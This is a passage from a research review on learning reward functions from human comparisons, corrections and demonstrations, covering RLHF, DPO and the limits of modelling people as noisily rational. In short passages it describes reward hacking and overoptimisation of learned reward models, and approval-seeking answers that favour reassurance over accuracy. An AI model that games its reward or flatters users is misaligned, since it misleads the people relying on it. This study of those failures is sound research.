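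The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in most of the robotics work, and the system keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Each answer makes the weights that agree with it more probable relative to the rest. The system then chooses the question that removes the most *volume* from the distribution, on average over the possible answers.

In a simple version, there are eight equally likely reward functions and the person never makes mistakes. If four of the functions give the first trajectory a higher reward and four the second, either answer rules out four. If they split seven to one, her answer rules out one with probability 7/8 and seven with probability 1/8, an average of 1.75. Three evenly split questions are enough to find the right reward function. Real people make mistakes, so the method lowers the weight of reward functions that are inconsistent with an answer instead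 of ruling them out.

Sadigh and colleagues generated both trajectories in each comparison, subject to the car's physics and with other vehicles moving around it. They also proved a bound on the number of comparisons needed. In a driving simulation, their method found the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose comparisons actively or did not create new trajectories. In a study with people, participants' answers led to reward functions similar to one another, perhaps because the participants wanted much the same kind of driving or because the features were too coarse to show how their preferences differed.

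Later work found that the volume a question removes can be a poor guide to which question to ask. If a person compares two identical trajectories, the noisily rational model gives each answer a probability of one half under every candidate reward function, so either answer halves every weight. This counts as removing half the volume, but the system has learned nothing. Choosing the question with the highest expected information avoids this mistake, because an answer that changes every weight by the same factor carries no information.

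A comparison has only two possible answers, so even a perfectly chosen one supplies at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out that this makes comparisons a slow way to learn a function with many continuous weights. Demonstrations contain more information but are hard to give well on a complicated robot, so their method uses both.

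### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

The best-known work on comparisons is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward function is hard to write, such as scrambling an egg. They replaced the weighted sum of hand-chosen features with a neural network, the *reward model* $\hat r$.

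A person watches two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each one to two seconds long. The reward model gives a score to every moment of each clip, based on what the agent observed ($o_t$) and did ($a_t$). The probability that she prefers the first clip is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option version of the noisily rational model. If the scores add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability of choosing the first is $e^2/(e^2+e)=0.73$. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

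Training adjusts the network to make people's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she chose the first clip and 1.31 if she chose the second, so a less probable choice changes the network more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the example's 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every predicted probability at 0.95, however different the clips are.

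Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning changes its policy to earn more predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses one clip from each pair, calls the pair a tie or says she can't tell. The reward model learns from the answers, and the agent then uses the updated model. Unlike a TAMER agent, this agent adds up predicted rewards over time, so it can accept a low reward now for higher rewards later.

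The system used little feedback compared with the agent's experience. It used 700 comparisons on simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and 5,500 on Atari games. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari game about $25.

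With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight robotics tasks. On the task with the four-legged robot Ant, human comparisons worked better than artificial ones based on the true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour robots that stood upright. The Atari results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people gave the agent credit for progress towards overtaking, and it did better than the reinforcement learning algorithm used for comparison. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback didn't get past the first level. The results with real people came from a single run per task.

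The method also worked for behaviours that had no existing reward function. From 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in less than an hour, the one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat.

Collecting feedback throughout training was important. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Inverse reward design addresses the same problem in hand-written rewards, which can also fail in situations their designers did not anticipate.

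### Where the 2017 method came from

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trace their basic approach to Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer, Michèle Sebag and others, who in 2012 and 2014 learned reward functions from people's preferences and then optimised them. Their work belonged to preference-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning with roots outside HRI. Akrour's group worked on small problems with hand-coded features and asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano's team asked about short clips instead, and so gathered about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

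The way the method questions people closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested their own method only on simulated answers. Fern and Tadepalli had also worked on assistants that infer a person's hidden goal, so this part of the method is linked to research on shared autonomy through the researchers involved, not the mathematics.

Robotics contributed more directly to how the system picks its questions. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They say this is similar to a method that Christian Daniel and others presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2014. This way of picking questions was one of the less successful parts of the system, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking them at random.

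"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes TAMER as an earlier system that also learned a reward function from people, but in much simpler settings. It groups TAMER with studies whose algorithms are less similar to its own. TAMER is therefore best seen as a precedent for modelling human judgements, not as the source of the paper's algorithm. The paper cites no work on coactive learning.

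Christiano and colleagues also describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. But the algorithm leaves out most of what was new in that framework. The agent doesn't expect the person to teach it, and its policy doesn't account for what it might learn from her next answer.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claims scale as its contribution, showing that comparisons from non-experts could train large neural networks on complicated tasks with a practical amount of human feedback. Warnell and colleagues object that this depends on a simulator and powerful hardware, because the agent needs about 10 million steps of practice while people give feedback. Their own method, Deep TAMER, needed a few thousand steps and ran on an ordinary laptop. This is a serious advantage for a physical robot but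 matters much less for a language model, which can produce millions of answers without mechanical wear.

### From video clips to written answers

To apply the method to a language model, developers replace the two clips with two answers to the same request. The reward model gives each whole answer a single score, and the comparison formula stays the same. This is the usual form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

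In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used human comparisons to fine-tune language models. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a model's text continuations. For summaries they used 60,000, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the original. People rated these summaries highly, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

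The reward model is reliable only for text like the text people have judged, so the training also penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, it maximises

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training makes an answer 20 times as probable as it was, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region does the same job for legible motion.

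In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to make a general assistant. People first wrote example answers for it to imitate, then ranked its answers to train the reward model. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Some developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the best policy for the objective above determines the reward it was optimised for, up to a constant for each request. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can use the comparison formula to train the language model directly. This method still assumes that people are noisily rational.

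By 2025, developers were also using rewards that need no human judgement. For its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers to mathematics and programming problems. For more open-ended requests, it kept reward models based on preferences. Human comparisons are most useful for requests like these, where a program cannot be used to check whether an answer is good.

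### Outcomes or decisions

The comparison formula assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. Knox, Stone and others questioned this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, and measured this by regret, or lost reward.

Two short clips of a robot crossing a room show the difference. Each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the robot takes three steps towards the door, and in the other it takes three steps away. It doesn't reach the door in either clip, so both have a total of −3 and the usual formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. But the robot that went the wrong way wasted three steps and needs three more to walk back, so its regret is 6, while the other robot's is 0. With regret in place of the total, the formula gives a probability of 0.998 that people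 prefer the robot that went towards the door.

Knox and his co-authors proved that the regret model can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one from unlimited comparisons of this kind, and that the usual model can't always do so. The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better. The idea is close to COACH, except that COACH compares an action with what the learner usually does, while regret compares it with the best the learner could do.

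Feedback in the 2017 experiments may also have reflected the quality of the agent's decisions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which is what the usual formula assumes. Yet people judging Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking a car before the agent had overtaken it. This helped the agent, but a learned "reward" that partly describes good decisions may mislead it if it later faces a situation in which different decisions are good.

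### Reward models that represent uncertainty

The 2017 system used its three reward models to get a rough measure of its uncertainty, which helped it choose questions. But the agent maximised the average of the three scores, so an answer that gets low scores from two models can still have the highest average if the third model's score is far too high.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), tried more cautious rules for language models. One rule scores each answer by its lowest score from any reward model, much as an agent using inverse reward design plans for the worst of its sampled weights. If three models score one answer at 2, 3 and 7, and another at 3.5, 3.5 and 3.8, this rule ranks the second answer higher, even though the first has the higher average.

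When a language model wrote many answers and the system picked the highest-scoring one, the cautious rules almost eliminated the harm from optimising too hard and improved performance by up to 70%. These tests used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how much real users would benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Sometimes all the models overrated the same kind of bad answer, and their agreement then led to high confidence where there should have been uncertainty. Groups of models trained separately from the start did better than groups that differed only in the last stage of training.

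## The model of human behaviour that the methods share, and where it fails

Most methods from human-robot interaction research assume that people's choices are noisily rational. This lets a robot learn from joystick input, a push or a written reward function in much the same way, but it also means that one wrong assumption about people can cause errors in many different methods.

### A choice from a set of options

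Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit a single formula. A person picks an option $c^*$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and the robot assumes that she picked it roughly because it served her reward function $r$:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

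The function $\psi$, called the *grounding*, translates each option into robot trajectories. The robot needs it because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press.

Suppose a woman switches the robot off while it is carrying her mug. Pressing the switch counts as choosing the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing would have counted as choosing the whole planned path. Standing still is worth 1 under both candidate rewards, while finishing the path is worth 4 under the first and −2 under the second. With $\beta=1$, the probability that she presses the switch is 0.05 under the first reward and 0.95 under the second. Her press is therefore evidence for the second reward, which the robot can use the next time it carries a mug.

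The other options a person had matter as much as the one she chose. If she tells a robot to keep out of the water, the robot could obey by standing still, but she would have said "stand still" if she wanted that.

Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, proxy rewards and the off switch. The same scheme also covers legible motion, shared autonomy and assistance games:

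| Case | Input | Alternatives | Quantity inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible motion (the person is the observer) | The robot's path so far | Other paths the robot could have taken | The robot's goal |
| Shared autonomy | A joystick movement | Other joystick movements from the same position | The object she wants |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A demonstration | Every other possible trajectory | Reward function |
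| Assistance games | An action in a shared task | Other actions open to her at that step | Reward parameters |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward function | Other reward functions she could have written | The reward she intended |
| Physical corrections | A push | Other pushes | Feature weights |
| Coactive learning | An improved trajectory | The robot's own trajectory | Feature weights |
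| Comparisons and RLHF | A choice between two clips or answers | The other clip or answer | Reward model |
| TAMER | A key press for good or bad | None in the model | Her rating of an action |

Some methods in the table fit the formula better than others. In assistance games where the person teaches the robot, the value of an action also includes its effect on the robot's belief. Coactive learning uses a simple update that doesn't depend on the formula, though Jeon and colleagues show that the robot can treat the person's improved trajectory as a comparison with its own.

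TAMER does not fit the framework, because it has no model of why a trainer would give one rating instead of another. The closest treatment within the framework takes a reward to mean that the robot did at least as well as the person expected, and a punishment to mean that it did worse. The dog-training experiment supports this reading, because people rated the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. But this would be a new method, because TAMER's algorithm does not interpret ratings this way.

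A common formula lets the robot combine evidence from different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, or work out which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate of the reward later. OpenAI later used the same order to train its instruction-following language models.

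### When the robot has the wrong set of options

When a person pushes the robot or demonstrates a task, the robot has to guess what else she could have done, whereas in a comparison it has the exact two options she saw. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the reward inference worse.

Suppose the arm is carrying a mug too high. Pushing its wrist would lower the mug a lot, and pushing its elbow would lower it a little. The person pushes the elbow. The robot considers two equally likely explanations:

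| What she wants | Push the wrist | Push the elbow | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug much lower | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The mug slightly lower | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With $\beta=1$, the robot concludes with 87% confidence that she wants the mug only slightly lower, since otherwise she would probably have pushed the wrist. But if she couldn't reach the wrist from where she was sitting, she could only push the elbow or do nothing. Her push is then equally likely under both explanations, so the robot should have stayed at 50%.

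The formula's predictions also depend on how the designer counts the options. If one path leads to a mug and nine almost identical paths lead to a plate, and all ten are equally good, the model predicts that she will go for the plate 90% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoided this in their 2026 block-building game by treating placements that differ only in position or rotation on the ground as a single action. In a kitchen, it is much less obvious which actions should count as the same.

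### Separating wants from mistakes

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her *planner*, meaning whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

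$$p(R)=\pi$$

For every reward function $R$ and every policy $\pi$, some planner maps $R$ to $\pi$, so the same behaviour can be explained by very different rewards. If a woman always reaches for the mug, she could want it and be good at getting what she wants, hate it and be perfectly bad at avoiding it, or want nothing and reach for mugs out of habit.

Watching the person in other environments can often resolve the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but it doesn't help here, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The possible loss is also large, because whatever a robot does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

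When too many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward turns the sensible explanation into its exact opposite, and this adds so little to the program that the two explanations are about equally simple.

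Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. "She wants to do whatever she does, and does it" needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account would also have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, since a sufficiently odd language could express the right explanation in a single character.

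Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. The hope is that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to solve the problem.

The noisily rational model is already an assumption of this kind. It rules out the woman who hates mugs and always picks them up, because it never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. Its weakness is that it treats every mistake as random. A planner could start out noisily rational and then adapt to a person's systematic errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that in 2019 Rohin Shah and others tried learning biases from demonstrations across similar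 tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

### How much harm a wrong model does

If no model of people will ever be perfect, it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues prove that it may not when actions are continuous. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong.

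In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter also lies between 0 and 1. People with high parameters tend to pick high numbers. She behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that if her parameter is below 0.001, she is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from one extremely narrow interval. If that interval is near 1 and the robot sees her pick a number from it, the robot infers a high parameter, although a very low one explains her choice far better.

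Nobody is likely to behave like this, and the proof depends on placing the oddity exactly where the data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked for conditions that exclude such cases. The main one, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires that an action that has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises does not become attractive again as it rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

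$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when the condition holds more strongly. Halving this average divergence halves the bound on the reward error.

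The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems. The theorem also assumes that the true reward would be identifiable if the robot had the right model of the person, so it doesn't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. It implies that improving a roughly correct model helps, but it gives no way to tell from behaviour alone whether the model is roughly correct.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on grids where an agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk a longer trip past lava to a goal of unknown value. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others cared too much about immediate reward and stopped early. As the bias grew, the reward error rose no faster than the theorem predicted.

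Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the pad was. It started with a model of a nearly perfect player, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed in more of a model trained on the real players. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and the "real" behaviour came from a model trained on all ten players' pooled data.

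The usual model, noisy rationality, may be far from correct. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed noisy rationality. Having the wrong model damaged the robots' inferences about reward much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the larger one at the top. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one.

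Assuming that people are more rational doesn't fix a model that is wrong about why they act, as the block-building game showed for a robot that takes a person's actions literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also derive the limit for any two goals. Suppose her action is one of $k$ equally good actions for her true goal and one of $m$ for the only other goal. If the robot initially gives the true goal a probability of $b$, then even if it assumes that she is perfectly rational, its belief can rise only to

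$$\frac{mb}{mb+k(1-b)}$$

With $b=0.1$, $k=1$ and $m=4$, this is 0.31, so the robot still thinks the other goal more likely.

### Becoming certain of a wrong answer

A robot can keep a full probability distribution over reward functions and still become almost certain of a wrong one. Suppose a robot arm is holding a cup too close to a person's body, so she pushes it down and away. The robot has no feature for distance from her body, and both of its candidate reward functions are wrong. Its model of her allows two actions at each step, pushing the arm or leaving it alone. A push has a probability of 0.30 under the first reward function and 0.25 under the second, so each push multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.2. If she keeps pushing, the robot becomes almost certain of the first.

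She pushes at every step. Each push multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by 0.30/0.25, or 1.2. The odds are about 6 to 1 after 10 pushes, 95 to 1 after 25, and 9,100 to 1 after 50. The robot then assigns a probability of 99.99% to the first reward, even though under that reward she should have left the arm alone most of the time.

More data makes this worse. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which hides how badly both rewards predicted her behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that methods of this kind look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether the set contains one. A robot that plans for the worst case under its belief has the same weakness, because the true reward isn't among the cases it considers.

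### Noticing that no available reward fits

Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer it along with the reward. If some available reward explains what the person does, she looks rational and the robot infers a high $\beta$. If none does, she looks random under all of them and the robot infers a low $\beta$. The method fixes the overall size of the reward weights, because otherwise larger weights and a higher $\beta$ would be indistinguishable.

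In the example of the 50 pushes, suppose the fixed value is $\beta=1$ and the robot also considers $\beta=0$. At $\beta=0$, both rewards give each push a probability of 0.5, which makes the 50 pushes about 120 billion times more likely than they are under the first reward at $\beta=1$. The pushes then provide no evidence about which reward is right, so the robot returns to its initial belief about the rewards.

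The researchers tested this on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a JACO arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference the model had no feature for, the robot assigned almost equal probability to all the weights and inferred the lowest values of $\beta$.

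The method failed when a missing feature was correlated with one in the robot's model. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Adding the demonstrations that went near the laptop lowered its confidence, so varied evidence helps.

The robot also had trouble with a feature that its model did include. The optimal way to keep the cup close to the table is to lower it to table height at once and leave it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise. One demonstration was usually not enough to identify the preference, but all 12 together were.

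### Learning less from puzzling pushes

Inferring $\beta$ and the weights together is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate $\beta$ from wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the person's push and $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. $k$ is the number of dimensions in the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort.

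Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and only downward force affects it. A push with 3 units of force downwards and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10, but 9 would have been enough to produce the same change in height, so the waste is 1. A push with 1 unit downwards and 3 sideways also has a squared size of 10, but 1 would have been enough, so the waste is 9. The estimate of $\beta$ from the second push is a ninth of the estimate from the first, and the person making the second push was probably trying to change something other than height.

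The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features can explain the push, using examples from earlier users whose intentions the researchers knew. It then multiplies the update that Losey and colleagues use by that probability. If a push would normally lower the weight on height by 0.8 and the probability is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.08.

Twelve new participants compared the cautious version with the ordinary one on four tasks. The versions did equally well on the two tasks where the robot's features included the one that needed correcting. On the two where that feature was missing, the cautious version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). Its weights also moved around less. Participants said it made fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't find it significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted.

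Bobu and colleagues' method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing. They suggest that a robot with low confidence could ask for clarification or ignore the correction. If it ignores the correction, it treats the person's push as a disturbance, as robots used to, and she can't change the behaviour she objects to. Asking seems better when a mistake could do harm.

The failure also gets harder to detect as the robot's set of possible rewards grows. A flexible model can find a reward that roughly explains almost any single input and treat whatever it doesn't explain as noise. Bobu and colleagues expect the robot to need much more input, and more varied input, before the failure becomes visible. This is a concern for neural-network reward models, which are far more flexible than a robot arm's three-weight reward model.

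### Teaching the robot what is missing

Once the robot detects that it lacks a feature, a person can try to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a 2021 method by Bobu, Dragan and others, she moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, for example, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. Ngui and colleagues explain that a neural network then learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each of these movements. The training also encourages similar values across all the starting points, and across all the end points. The robot can use the new feature like any other, and the person doesn't have to demonstrate the whole task.

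The network can learn only from its input. When Ngui and colleagues tried to teach this method to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup, the network learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its input included the objects' positions but not whether the cup was open. Someone had to anticipate that this might matter, just as the designer of a training map has to anticipate lava.

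### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies assume that a machine should serve people's preferences if it can find out what they are. Tan Zhi-Xuan and others dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects.

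Some of the evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann collect supports the same conclusion. People describe their values differently when the order of survey questions changes. In one study of risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the researchers argued with them. If a person's stated preference depends on which question came first, even a robot that infers it perfectly has learned a preference that is partly accidental.

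Approval of an AI system's answers raises a related problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call approval an imperfect proxy because it tends to neglect each answer's later consequences. Someone may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one and regret it a month later.

One possible answer is that $r$ doesn't mathematically have to be a preference. A reward function is only a score, and it could measure how well a robot meets the standards for a nurse or a driver. But people's choices can be used to infer that score only if they are evidence of it. A passenger who tells a car to hurry shows that she wants to go faster, which may be very little evidence of how a car ought to drive.

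Designers could also keep some matters out of the learning. Jeon and colleagues think that adapting to the user may be desirable for a home robot, but that the designers of a self-driving car might need to impose certain constraints in advance. The car could then learn how gently its passenger likes it to brake without learning to ignore red lights. Preferences would remain the target for matters of taste and comfort, where the objection is weakest.

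Reward learning doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. For example, a self-driving car might learn a great deal about its passenger from her choices without learning anything about the cyclist it is overtaking.

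## What motivated the work, and what would have happened anyway

Funders who care about alignment can pay for research aimed at it, or hope that robotics research will produce useful ideas anyway. The better choice depends partly on why researchers did the work described so far, and partly on what would have happened if none of them had worried about powerful AI.

### Aims and funders

The table lists one paper for each case. Three of the funders listed support work on the risks of advanced AI: the Future of Life Institute, CHAI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

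| Paper | Stated aim | Funders thanked | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 (Knox and Stone) | Teach agents without many costly trials | National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA | University of Texas at Austin |
| Legible motion, 2014 (Dragan and Srinivasa) | Motion suited to working beside people | NSF, Office of Naval Research, Intel | Carnegie Mellon |
| Shared autonomy, 2015 (Javdani and colleagues) | Make remote control of a robot easier | NSF, DARPA, Okawa Foundation, Office of Naval Research | Carnegie Mellon |
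| Assistance games, 2016 (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Define the value alignment problem | DARPA, Berkeley Deep Drive, CHAI, Future of Life Institute, Defense Sciences Office, NSF | UC Berkeley |
| Inverse reward design, 2017 (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Limit the harm from badly specified rewards | CHAI, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Air Force Office of Scientific Research, NSF | UC Berkeley; one author also at OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute |
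| Physical corrections, 2017 (Bajcsy and colleagues) | Learn from a push while the task is under way | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Air Force Office of Scientific Research | UC Berkeley, Rice University |
| Human preferences, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | Train agents on goals that are hard to write as rewards | None | Mainly OpenAI and DeepMind |

None of the three papers from before 2016 names a funder concerned with AI risk, while all three Berkeley papers from 2016 and 2017 do. This doesn't show that motives changed, because the Future of Life Institute was founded only in 2014, and university labs had almost no such funding to apply for in 2009.

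The other funding sources are even weaker evidence of motive. All six university papers acknowledge NSF funding, but some of it came through graduate fellowships, which support a student rather than a topic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their definition of the alignment problem with partial funding from a DARPA programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery.

Open Philanthropy, the Air Force and the NSF all funded two 2017 papers with different aims, one on inverse reward design and one on physical corrections. The papers also share an author, Dragan. In the first, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped to contribute to the "general study of the value alignment problem", and they explain in a footnote that by "robot" they mean any artificial agent. In the second, which is about household robots, Bajcsy and colleagues meant an actual robot arm. The open problems they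 list are robotics problems, such as handling more features, learning preferences about timing, and deciding when a lesson from one task applies to the next.

A paper can also have indirect support from a safety funder it doesn't name. Christiano and colleagues thank people who read drafts and the contractors who compared clips. But Open Philanthropy had announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, in March 2017, three months before the paper appeared. The paper's text is better evidence of motive. It connects the difficulty of writing reward functions to concerns about misaligned AI, and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei had helped write the year before.

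### Smooth collaboration was the usual goal

Most of the human-robot interaction research in these cases aimed to make robots easier to work with and more useful, although the field can look like a modest kind of safety research concerned with robots that might hit people. Dragan and Srinivasa objected that robot motion was "purely functional", which is fine for a robot working alone but unhelpful to a person who has to work around it. They hoped to make collaboration more seamless. Javdani and colleagues wanted to relieve people of tedious joystick work and make some previously impossible tasks possible.

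Engineers already knew how to make robots physically safe for people to push. Losey and colleagues call this safety crucial when choosing how to control a robot, and credit impedance control with achieving it. But a robot that gives way safely when pushed will still go back to doing the task wrong, and this is the problem they took on.

Of the robotics-era work, TAMER had the motive closest to safety. Knox and Stone expected learning agents to move into areas such as driving and financial investment, where every failed trial does real harm, and hoped that human trainers could reduce failures. Another motive, given in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009), was to let people without technical training teach an agent new tasks by simple means.

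These cases therefore support a connection between making robots convenient and alignment, because a robot is only convenient if it can work out what its user wants, and working out what people want is also a large part of alignment. They don't show that preventing small accidents prepares a field to prevent large disasters.

### What the researchers said about their reasons

Dragan has explained how she got from human-robot interaction to AI alignment. When Conn (2017), in *Anca Dragan Interview*, asked her about a conference on beneficial AI and the resulting principles, which she had signed, she started with robotics. She said roboticists had defined how a robot should move without taking people into account, and had defined learning from demonstration as if people could demonstrate perfectly. She expected AI researchers in general to keep discovering assumptions like these, including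 the assumption that somebody knows the right objective and can write it down. She thought an agent should instead be uncertain about its objective and treat what people do as evidence about it.

Dragan's two examples match her own research. Legible motion takes the observer into account, and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL) proves that the best teacher doesn't always demonstrate like an expert. The interview shows that a robotics researcher could see a central idea of alignment as a generalisation of problems in her own field. It is weaker evidence of how she first came to the idea, because by January 2017 the CIRL paper was out, she was a co-principal investigator of CHAI, and her interviewer worked with an organisation concerned about AI risk.

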